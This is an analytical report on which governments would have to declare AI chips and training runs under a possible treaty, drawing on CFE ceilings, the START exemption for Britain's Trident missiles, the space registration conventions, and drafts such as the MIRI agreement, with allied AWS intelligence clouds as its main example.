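The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks there. This main limit applied regardless of a tank's nationality, so an American tank in Germany counted toward NATO's total just as a German one did.

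Limits by alliance stopped making sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and three of its former members joined NATO in March 1999. That November the treaty's 30 parties signed a revised version, the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which they had negotiated in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It set national ceilings on the equipment each state held anywhere in the treaty area, and territorial ceilings on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on each state's land, whichever state they belonged to.

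The table gives battle tank ceilings for six of the 30 countries. The last column is the number of foreign tanks a country could host while keeping its full national quota at home.

| Country | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Britain | 843 | 843 | 0 |
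| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None, because its territory is outside Europe | – |

If Germany kept 3,400 of its own tanks at home and hosted 900 American and 300 British ones, the 4,600 tanks on its soil would be within its territorial ceiling of 4,704. The American tanks would also count toward the 1,812 allowed to the United States, and the British tanks toward Britain's 843. Each foreign tank would count toward both its owner's total and its host's, but this would not inflate either total because nobody had any reason to add the two together.

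If the United States then stationed another 150 tanks in Germany, the total there would be 4,750, or 46 over the limit, even though the United States would still be well below its national ceiling. Both governments would be in breach, because Article V required Germany to limit the foreign tanks it let in and separately required the United States to limit the tanks it kept on other countries' land.

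Each state also had to report both its own equipment and any foreign equipment it allowed on its territory. Inspectors would therefore have American and German figures for the same tanks, and could investigate if they differed. The host had to explicitly consent to a deployment in advance, unless a UN Security Council resolution provided for it.

The rules allowed for temporary movements. Germany could exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks for an exercise or a temporary deployment, and by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. If a temporary deployment exceeded the ceiling by more than 153 tanks, a conference would be held within seven days, where the host and the visiting state would both have to explain the deployment. Tanks in transit did not count towards the ceiling if they spent no more than 21 days in any one country and 42 days in all.

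Aircraft and helicopters had national ceilings but no territorial ones. This is probably because they can move between countries within hours, which would soon make a count by location out of date. An AI training run is also easier to move between countries than the chips it runs on, which are more like tanks.

The 1999 agreement also dealt with a loophole that intelligence agencies might use in a computing treaty. A country could exempt some armoured infantry fighting vehicles held by internal security forces, such as a paramilitary police force. The limit was the number it had reported in 1990, 5% of its national ceiling for armoured vehicles, or 100, whichever was greatest. For Britain, 5% came to about 150. Any vehicles above the limit counted towards the army's quota, so a government gained little by relabelling army vehicles as police vehicles.

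The agreement never took effect. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as they said it had promised to do. Russia ratified it, and its lower house of parliament, the State Duma, urged the others to follow. The Duma's appeal, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, complained of "grey areas" in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had never joined the treaty. The complaint had a basis in the counting rules, because an American tank that moved from Germany to Estonia would leave the treaty area and no longer count toward either the German or the American total.

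In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty after 150 days, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members responded by suspending their participation. The two-ceiling system is therefore good evidence of what 30 governments were willing to sign, but there is no record of how it would have worked.

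### Two ceilings for chips

If a computing treaty copied this system, it might give Spain a territorial ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents and the Netherlands a national ceiling of 40,000. If a Dutch ministry used 5,000 H100-equivalents on Amazon's servers in Aragón, they would count against both ceilings. Spain and the Netherlands would both report them, and inspectors could compare the figures. Australia would be both host and user of the chips that ASD used in Canberra, so those chips would count against both its territorial and national ceilings.

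The CFE system had only two accounts, national and territorial, while a cloud can involve three states. Under the 1999 agreement, a State Party had to account for and control every tank in the area. This was reasonable for tanks, which belong to armies, but the chips in Canberra may belong to Amazon. If the national account followed the user, as in the Aragón example, the United States would have nothing to report about any allied cloud. If it followed the company's nationality, the chips ASD uses would count against the American national ceiling and the Australian territorial ceiling. Every AWS sale to an ally would then use up part of the American quota, and no account would record that the user was an Australian intelligence agency.

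The exemptions would also need to change. Armies need weeks to move tanks, and a few weeks of transit do little harm. But 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If a treaty ignored foreign use that lasted less than 42 days, an agency could finish training a very large model on an ally's servers before anyone had to count the computing it used.

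Requiring the host's consent would be useful in a computing treaty because governments would have to find out who was using data centres on their territory. Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, reportedly kept its recordings on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, and nobody has shown that the Dutch government knew. Under a CFE-style rule, Israel would have needed Dutch agreement first. To enforce that rule, the Netherlands would have to make cloud companies identify their foreign government customers.

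### Britain's missiles from an American store

Britain's nuclear deterrent consists of four submarines armed with Trident II missiles. Britain makes the warheads but draws the missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia. American and Soviet negotiators had to decide how to treat these missiles when they were limiting their own countries' long-range missiles and bombers.

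The Soviet Union worried that the United States would get around treaty limits by arming its allies. Treaties usually address this concern with a non-circumvention clause, a promise not to evade the limits through other states. SALT II, a 1979 American-Soviet treaty that never entered into force, contained a broad clause barring each side from circumventing the limits "through any other state or states, or in any other manner."

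In the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to transfer the weapons it limited to third states. They exempted any "patterns of cooperation" that either side already had with a third state when they signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, a copy of the treaty annex. According to the American government's explanation, reproduced in the Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, both sides accepted that the only existing pattern involving such transfers was between the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union had none, and the treaty forbade it to start one.

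New START, the successor treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the same arrangement. Article XIII also forbids each side to take on international obligations that conflict with the treaty, according to the text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In its analysis of the treaty, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the American government read the phrase "obligations or undertakings" to include informal arrangements between governments as well as written agreements.

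The exemption left British forces outside the limits. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Britain said in 2021 that its stockpile would be no more than 260 warheads. The United States and Britain could therefore have had up to 1,810 warheads between them while Russia was limited to 1,550, although Britain does not deploy its whole stockpile.

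### What Moscow objected to and what Washington replied

Soviet negotiators first tried to limit the exemption to the Trident II and, when that failed, to submarine-launched missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*. The United States refused both times. It defined the pattern as helping Britain to maintain an independent deterrent, so a future British weapon of a different type would also be exempt.

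The United States made two concessions. Its formal statement endorsed Britain's intention to keep its deterrent to a minimum, because the Soviets were uneasy about unlimited American help to Britain. In July 1990 it also promised to treat any long-range missile launched from American soil as American, which prevented it from testing its own designs at home under a British label. A launch from a British submarine would be a matter for Britain alone. The chief Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied with these assurances.

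The Soviet Union still stated on record that it might treat American help to Britain as a reason to withdraw from START if that help both circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance. This gave Moscow no right to inspect British submarines or limit their missiles. Its only remedy would have been to end a treaty it otherwise wanted to keep, which is a poor response to a small violation. The arrangement lasted partly because the British force was small, with a few hundred warheads compared with the 6,000 that START allowed each side.

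START required the United States to notify Moscow within 48 hours of completing a missile transfer to Britain, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The New START form, which the US Department of Defense has published, required the type and number of missiles, their unique identifiers, and the date and place of the transfer. Russia could therefore tell a transferred missile from a missing one. The form did not cover how many warheads Britain would put on a missile or where the submarine carrying it would go.

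Even this limited reporting embarrassed the British government. In 2011, citing a leaked American document, the Daily Telegraph reported a secret deal to give Russia information about Britain's missiles. P. J. Crowley, the State Department's spokesman, called the story "bunk" in an email quoted in TIME's *Did Obama Sellout Britain To Russia On Sub Nukes?*. He said the United States had simply carried the notification procedure over from START.

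The reports depended on relations between Washington and Moscow. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States stopped sharing its updated data in March and began withholding notifications in June, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The department called these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. The withheld notifications presumably included those of any transfers to Britain, although Britain had no part in the dispute. The duty to report transfers ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the five-year extension recorded in NTI's *New START Treaty*.

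### An exemption for allied clouds

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their governments' AI computing and not to transfer advanced chips to third states, with the same exemption for existing cooperation. The British contract of 2021 and the Australian one of 2024 would predate the treaty. Washington could say that they were part of a long-standing pattern of intelligence cooperation. China would probably try to limit the exemption to the existing contracts, or to a fixed number of chips, much as Moscow tried to limit it to the Trident II.

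The breadth of the exemption would matter more for chips than it did for missiles. Britain cannot expand its deterrent quickly because submarines take years to build, whereas AWS could fill a server hall in months. If the treaty capped American government computing at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ASD installed another 50,000 in Canberra to run models that it shared with American agencies, the two allies could have 150,000 between them without breaking the treaty. A treaty could exempt the existing contracts but limit their size, whereas START set no limit on British missiles.

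The START wording also fits a private supplier badly. The two governments promised not to transfer missiles, and the American government controlled the sale of Tridents to Britain, but AWS supplies Australia under a commercial contract. If a computing treaty only forbade governments to transfer chips, a sale by Amazon might not count as a transfer, and Washington would then not need the exemption. To cover such sales, the clause would have to bar each government from letting its companies make them.

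The United States' promise about launches from its own soil would work for computing. Any training run in Virginia could count as American, even if ASD had ordered it and would keep the model. A run in Canberra would be Australia's responsibility, and nobody would declare it if Australia had not joined the treaty.

Reports of transfers would also be useful. The United States could tell China that AWS had delivered 4,000 chips to an Australian agency and list their serial numbers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) includes unique identifiers among the established methods for verifying nuclear agreements. Baker also argues that secrecy about data centre locations is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. However, an American report on Canberra would disclose an ally's site rather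 than one of its own, and the story about British missiles suggests that the ally's press would notice.

New START's rules on bombers offer a way to report chips without revealing their exact location. Neither side could permanently base its strategic weapons abroad, but bombers could visit other countries. If a visit lasted more than 24 hours, the owner had to report either the specific place or one of a list of regions, such as Northern Europe or Oceania. The United States could likewise report 4,000 chips in Oceania without revealing which Australian building held them. China would know that the chips existed but would have little chance of checking that they were still there.

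### Satellites with one registrar

Partners in a space launch can choose which of them will register the satellite. The Registration Convention of 1975 defines a "launching State" as a state that launches an object or arranges for its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch, according to the text held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. One satellite can therefore have several launching states.

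If a British ministry paid an American company to launch a satellite from Florida, Britain and the United States would both be launching states. Article II of the Registration Convention requires them to decide together which one will register the satellite, according to the copy published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. That state enters the satellite in its national register and sends the details to the UN Secretary-General, so the satellite is counted only once. The two states can still make a separate agreement about jurisdiction over it, according to the NTI copy.

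The choice of registrar does not affect who pays for damage. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. If Britain registered the satellite and a piece of it destroyed a Canadian warehouse worth $10 million, Canada could demand all $10 million from the United States, which could then ask Britain for its share. The partners can agree in advance how to divide the cost, but their agreement does not reduce what Canada can claim from either one.

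A victim of damage on the ground does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The best-known claim arose in 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. It had launched the satellite alone, so the case did not test the rule on joint liability.

### One registrar for a cloud

For AI computing, a treaty could define the host state, the user state and the provider's home state as joint participants in a cloud and let them choose one to declare it. Australia would be the natural choice for the Canberra sites. Spain, the Netherlands and the United States could agree on which of them would declare the Dutch ministry's servers in Aragón. The other parties would receive one declaration for each cloud and know which state to ask about it.

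Shared liability would be a much larger change. Under existing law, the United States is not liable for a forbidden run in Canberra just because an American company owns the servers. Under the space model, it would be liable for the whole run whenever AWS supplied the cloud, even if no American official knew about it. The United States accepted that liability for rockets, which rarely hurt anyone and which American companies cannot launch without a government licence. It would be much less likely to accept it for everything that foreign agencies do on American-owned servers. If it did, it would have a strong reason to demand access to those agencies' usage records, and the agencies would resist.

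The liability rule also concerns damage, such as a destroyed warehouse, for which compensation is a clear remedy. A training run above a legal limit might not damage anyone, so the treaty would have to specify what the partners jointly owed, such as stopping the run and deleting every copy of the model. The United States might be unable to do either on a site it could not enter.

The space convention does not name a default registrar when partners cannot agree on one, so the object may go unregistered. Partners in a secret cloud might welcome such a disagreement because it could leave their computing unregistered. A computing treaty could avoid this by making the host responsible for registration until the partners gave notice of another choice.

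Other states learn little about a satellite from its registration. The registering state must report the satellite's basic orbit and "general function", but governments describe spy satellites in very general terms, and the convention has no inspectors to find out more. Under a similar rule, Britain might describe GCHQ's cloud as "government data processing", which would be true but reveal almost nothing. Other countries can at least track a satellite by radar and compare its orbit with the register, but they have no comparable way to watch a training run inside a building.

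Hermida (2003) notes that critics also faulted the convention over satellites sold in orbit to a state that took no part in the launch. Only a launching state can be the state of registry, so the new owner cannot take over the entry. Hermida thought that careful interpretation could solve the problem without an amendment. The problem would arise far more often with clouds, because customers change without anyone moving a machine. If the Dutch ministry gave up its 5,000 chips in Aragón and a Norwegian agency rented them the next day, the declaration would name the wrong user, and Norway would have had no say in who made the declaration.

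## What do signed and proposed AI agreements say about who reports?

The first binding treaty on AI does not require governments to count chips or report training runs. Researchers have drafted agreements that would require both, but no government has adopted one. The signed treaty would not affect the British and Australian clouds, while the most detailed draft might require two governments to report the same computing job run on them.

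### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage from design to retirement.

The strictest duty, in Article 3, requires each party to apply the convention to AI work by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary, these private actors include companies under contract to a public authority. If Britain's health ministry hired AWS to run software that ranked patients for treatment, Britain would have to ensure that AWS's work met the convention's standards.

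It is less clear whether AWS being an American company would give the United States the same duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a summary by a Washington think tank, interprets the article as covering a company only when it works for the public authorities of the state concerned. On that interpretation, only Britain would have the strict duty for the health ministry's software, and the United States would have it for AWS's work for American agencies. Article 3 doesn't say this explicitly, but the interpretation is sensible because American officials have no say in how a British ministry treats patients.

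A looser rule covers all other private activity. Each party must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles to companies or take other measures, and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The EU declared that it would apply the principles, through its AI Act, to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. The declaration therefore covers Amazon's commercial AI services in Spain, wherever Amazon has its headquarters.

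The convention largely exempts intelligence work, because a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Council of Europe commentary, this holds whatever type of organisation does the work, so the exemption would cover AWS's work for GCHQ. Exempt work must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties. The convention does not cover national defence at all. ASD reports to Australia's defence minister, so Australia could probably use either exclusion if it joined.

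The national security exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it could cover some uses of a shared cloud and not others. Under the commentary, ordinary law enforcement stays within the convention when national security is not at stake. If GCHQ and a police force ran the same voice recognition software on the same servers, GCHQ to follow foreign spies and the police to find child abusers, Britain would have to apply the convention to the police searches but not to GCHQ's.

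Even for work that the convention covers, the reports would contain little about computing. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply Article 3. Such a report might describe a new law or a complaints office. The article does not require a list of data centres, chips or models. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, which would include many training runs. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova concluded from the negotiating documents that the level of protection had fallen during the talks.

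By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Britain and the United States signed on the first day but had not ratified. Australia had not signed, but it can, because the convention allows countries that took part in the drafting to sign and the Council of Europe lists Australia among them.

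The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, including three member states. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, and the first reports might not arrive until 2029. Britain and the United States have no duty to report under it until they ratify.

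### A draft that counts chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the full text of a possible treaty, with a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. They accept that governments have no political will for such a treaty today and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

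The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would receive the reports. The draft treaty would ban training runs above a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP and the Strict Threshold would need advance approval.

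Article IV requires each party to tell the technical body about any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, whether the party itself or "any entity within its jurisdiction" conducts it. A government would therefore have to report a private company's run even if the run was not attributable to the state.

### When two governments must report one run

If GCHQ asked AWS engineers in Britain to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, Britain would have to report the run, because its own agency ordered it and because the engineers work on British territory. The United States would also have to report it if "jurisdiction" includes US legal authority over AWS.

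Article II defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction", and the rest of the draft supports both readings. Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions". The second word would be redundant if a state's jurisdiction ended at its borders, which suggests that the duty also covers a state's companies abroad. But the commentary on Article VIII, which restricts research, gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues use the word there to mean a place. If it means the same in Article IV, only Britain has to report.

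The result also depends on who "conducts" the run, and that term is undefined too. If GCHQ's own analysts train the model and AWS only keeps the servers working, Britain is clearly the party conducting it. The United States would have to report only if supplying the machines counts as conducting the run. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word, and it would mean that every cloud company conducts its customers' training.

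Reporting the same run twice would do little harm, because the limits in this system apply to each run separately and a duplicate would not use up anyone's quota. A missing report could be much more serious. Article II requires the other parties to assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits in Article IV is aimed at superintelligence. Article XII lets them respond to credible evidence of such work with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. If London and Washington each left the report to the other, they could expose an allied site to that suspicion.

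Another clause could require allies to report on each other. A party that discovers a run above the thresholds, by its own checks or otherwise, must report it to the technical body and halt it. The clause does not limit this duty to runs in the party's own jurisdiction. Read literally, it would oblige the United States to report and stop an undeclared Australian run that American intelligence discovered, although the United States has no authority to stop a run inside an Australian building. Scher and colleagues probably had each party's domestic companies in mind.

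Australia and Britain could not avoid the limits by splitting a training run between them. Suppose ASD trained a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP in Canberra and GCHQ continued training it in Britain with another 5 × 10²³. If the two stages counted as one run, their total of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the Strict Threshold. If GCHQ's stage counted as "post-training" (further training of an existing model), it would exceed the separate limit of 10²³. The technical body would still have to learn that both stages involved the same model.

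### Registering the chips

Article V requires each party to report hardware regardless of its use. Each party must ensure that all "covered chip clusters" within its jurisdiction are in facilities it has declared. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips that has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and is either in one place or connected by a fast enough link. Each party must give the technical body a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers.

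Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. That is about 0.04% of the Australian contract's initial value. Any top-secret cloud that runs modern speech recognition for several agencies would probably exceed the limit.

The article could also lead two governments to register the same chips, because it refers to each party's register of "their" clusters, which could mean the clusters on a state's territory or those its companies own. If the United States and Australia both listed Amazon's chips in Canberra, the technical body could match the serial numbers and count the chips once. If both governments left them out, this check would not reveal the omission.

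Both governments would have to take part when chips crossed a border between them. A party must give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer, the technical body must approve it, and the sending and receiving states must coordinate with that body on the route and receipt.

If Australia stayed out of the agreement, the parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. ASD could still rent computing from a data centre in a member country, under the technical body's monitoring, but this would be a poor substitute for its own cloud. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could ban such rentals later if necessary.

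### What 1,000 chips can do

A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full rated speed would perform 9.89 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would take about 2.8 hours to perform 10²² FLOP and 11.7 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives times for other cluster sizes. The rows for 430 and 4,300 chips use the earlier estimates for 1% and 10% of the Australian contract.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (must report) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
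|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 430 | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days | 27 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 4,300 | 39 minutes | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days |

These are minimum times. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need seven hours to reach the Monitored Threshold and 29 days to reach the Strict Threshold. Even so, a cluster of modest size for a commercial AI company could be used to break the training ban in a month.

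Article IV does not cover jobs that only run a trained model, but tuning a model might reach the Monitored Threshold, depending on the model's size. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens of an agency's own intercepts, roughly 13 billion words, would use about 10²² FLOP. Tuning a speech model with 1 billion parameters on the same text would use 1% of that.

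The duty to register is much broader than the duty to report runs. It would apply to 1,000 H100-equivalents that GCHQ used only to transcribe and translate recordings. Britain would also have to accept continuous monitoring of how the agencies used them.

Registration might require GCHQ to move its chips. Parties would have to gather smaller clusters into facilities that inspectors could monitor, and the staged plan in the draft's appendix would relocate clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. But an agency that isolates its computers from outside networks would have to give up that isolation or put its own staff and locks in the new building. The draft also encourages parties to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, whereas a top-secret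 cloud is useful partly because the data and the AI are on the same system.

### Classified work under the draft

The draft does not exempt military or intelligence computing. Scher and colleagues accept that military and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored, but insist that inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was using the sites for dangerous work.

Article VII allows different checks at sensitive sites, which might include more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who get in. The commentary acknowledges that other parties might see this as unfair. If the technical body decided that the available checks could not give enough assurance, the agency would have to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. A government could therefore limit what inspectors saw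 in its intelligence cloud, but it might lose the use of the AI chips as a result.

The rules for approving training runs are stricter. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the party must give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. GCHQ could therefore have to admit Chinese officials for a job that 1,000 chips could finish in an afternoon.

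The commentary lists classified data among the material inspectors might see. To prevent leaks, it relies on measures such as access logs and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices or data away. Those would stop someone copying a file of intercepted calls, but an inspector who had read it would still know whose calls GCHQ was recording. Nuclear safeguards give classified military work more protection.

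Article X also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. China's government would therefore learn the location of GCHQ's AI chips from Britain's register. The United States would receive the same information, although it probably knows much of it already.

Inspections of suspected undeclared sites would work differently. The state where the site stands must grant access within 24 hours, so Australia would have to open a site in Canberra even if AWS ran it. The Executive Council must first agree unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection of an allied site that China wanted to inspect, and China could block inspections of its own sites.

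The operator of a data centre might also have to report. Article VII includes, as one possible form of monitoring, a declaration by the operator of the jobs its chips run. If the ABC's report is right, AWS's local subsidiary will operate the Australian cloud. Australia would then register the chips, ASD or its contractor would supply the facts about training runs, and the American-owned subsidiary would declare the jobs the chips run for ten intelligence agencies.

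Scher and colleagues also sketch how countries might reach this system in stages, with much narrower reporting duties early on. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries would volunteer figures such as the number of their large data centres. Australia could then withhold its cloud's location. But if American agencies ran one of the reported systems on Australian servers, the United States might have to disclose the site to China.

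### Other proposals

Most other proposals would also need someone to report chips or their use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including the draft by Scher and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on how much computing people use, and four require an authority's approval before training starts.

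Proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues would make cloud companies check who their customers are. This gives the provider's home state a more obvious role than a register of buildings does. Washington could require AWS to identify every customer worldwide, much as banks must, and AWS would know that its customer in Canberra was ASD without seeing the agency's work. The check would add nothing if ASD had bought the machines outright and AWS only maintained them.

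The comparison records which measures each proposal contains, but not which government would have to supply the information when the host, the user and the company's home state differ. It also has no category for military or classified computing. Koopmanschap and Barten state that they examined only technical feasibility and did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Those frictions might be manageable for a data centre in Virginia that an American company runs for American customers, but they are the main difficulty with a British intelligence cloud that an American company supplies.

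Their technical findings still matter for deciding who should report. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch's separate survey of the largest data centres located the buildings that hold only about 15% of the chips. The survey did not look for smaller sites, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but it still seems easier to learn from sales records who owns chips than where they are. An American report based on Amazon's purchases could show that the company had acquired chips, but Australia would have to report where they were.

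Satellites would not fill that gap for a small cloud. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hall with 1,000 chips would probably look like any other government building with extra cooling.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to prevent violations at sites they already monitor, because they can have the power cut as a last resort. Inspectors could technically have the power cut at a top-secret cloud too, but GCHQ would lose its translation and search tools during whatever operation they were supporting. No British government has indicated that it would let foreign inspectors make that decision.

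## Who holds the facts that a declaration needs, and who can block their release?

A government can declare only what it knows or can find out, and when its agency uses a foreign company's cloud, several parties each hold some of the facts. A full declaration might give the site, the chips' types, serial numbers and electricity use, the kind of work they do, the identity of the model and the FLOP used in a training run.

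The table lists who is likely to know each fact about a top-secret cloud that AWS supplies to an ally. The entries are inferences from how cloud services usually work, because neither Britain nor Australia has published its contract.

| Fact | Agency using the cloud | AWS | US government | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Yes | Yes | Only if the ally or AWS tells it | Perhaps a delivery address |
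| Chip types and serial numbers | Yes, if it keeps an inventory | Yes, for chips it installs | Some export records | Yes, at the time of sale |
| Electricity use | Yes, if it sees the meter readings | Yes, if its staff run the site | No | Only the chips' rated maximum |
| Kind of work | Yes | Partly, if it sees usage records | Only if the agency shares it | No |
| Identity of the model | Yes | Only if it supplied the model | Only if an American agency supplied it or the ally shares it | No |
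| FLOP used | Yes | An upper limit, if it sees usage records | No | No |

Broadly, AWS knows what hardware is in the cloud, and the agency knows what it is used for. Amazon may also be the chip maker, because it designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and nobody has said publicly which chips are in either cloud.

The two kinds of knowledge can lead to different conclusions about the same run. Suppose an agency trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 20 days. AWS could record 480,000 chip-hours, which at full rated speed would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. If the chips actually ran at 40% of that speed, the true figure would be about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, below the threshold. Only the agency could show this, because it knows the size of the model and how much text it trained on.

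Commercial cloud providers know more about their customers' work than their denials suggest. Microsoft's review of the Israeli defence ministry's account, for example, found evidence of AI use from business records alone. AWS says that it has no "visibility" into what customers run. But The Jerusalem Post's *IDF used Amazon AI to identify Palestinians in Gaza, NAZA director claims*, citing a Guardian investigation from November 2026, reports that in early 2024 the Israeli military notified Amazon that it would upload 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for facial recognition. Both statements could be true, since a customer can tell a provider what a job is for even if the provider can't look inside it, though GCHQ would have much less reason to tell Amazon anything.

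### When an ally must consent

Intelligence agencies share secrets on the understanding that the recipient won't release them without the supplier's consent. British judges call this the control principle, and they tested it in the case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. Pakistan detained him in 2002, and the United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay. In 2008 his lawyers asked the High Court in London for documents held by the British government that might show his confessions came from torture.

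The court ruled in his favour that August but left out of the published judgment seven short paragraphs summarising what American officials had told MI5 about his treatment. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, had certified that publishing them would risk serious harm to national security, because the United States might share less intelligence with Britain. The High Court decided in October 2009 to publish them anyway, and all three appeal judges agreed, according to the Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010). The paragraphs described shackling, sleep deprivation and threats, which the judges thought could count as "at the very least cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment".

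According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010), Sir Anthony May, one of the appeal judges, saw the case as a balance between two principles. An ally's refusal was therefore a strong reason for secrecy, but it did not automatically prevent release. How strong a reason is less clear, because an American court had already published similar findings. The International Business Times reported Miliband's claim that the judges would have upheld the control principle if the American court had not done so. Parliament later passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which bars courts from ordering the release of intelligence material in cases like Mohamed's.

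The American reaction was milder than Miliband had feared. According to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010), a White House spokesman said the administration was "deeply disappointed", but another official, speaking anonymously, expected no broad review of intelligence sharing. Still, Miliband, a British minister, had spent almost 18 months resisting the release of seven paragraphs. Ministers would write a treaty declaration themselves, and a judge probably would not order them to include anything Washington wanted to keep secret.

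Washington's objection would be strongest where the information was originally American. Suppose the National Security Agency gave ASD a model, and ASD trained it further using 5 × 10²² FLOP. Australia could release the FLOP figure, because ASD had counted it. But the information about the model's name and abilities came from the Americans, and Washington could refuse to let Australia declare it. If the treaty required those details, Australia would have to either violate the treaty or betray the confidence of its closest intelligence partner. The other parties would not accept an understanding with an ally as an excuse for a violation.

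Washington would have a weaker claim to block release of the number of chips in Canberra, since Australian officials can count them themselves. It might have a stronger claim over the cloud's security design, because AWS built its first top-secret cloud for American agencies and parts of that design may be classified in the United States.

The same rule could let an ally block an American declaration. If Australian officials told their American counterparts in confidence where the three data centres were, the United States would need Australia's consent to report the addresses. If the United States learned the addresses from AWS's shipping records instead, the control principle would not strictly apply, because no ally had supplied the information, but Australia would still object.

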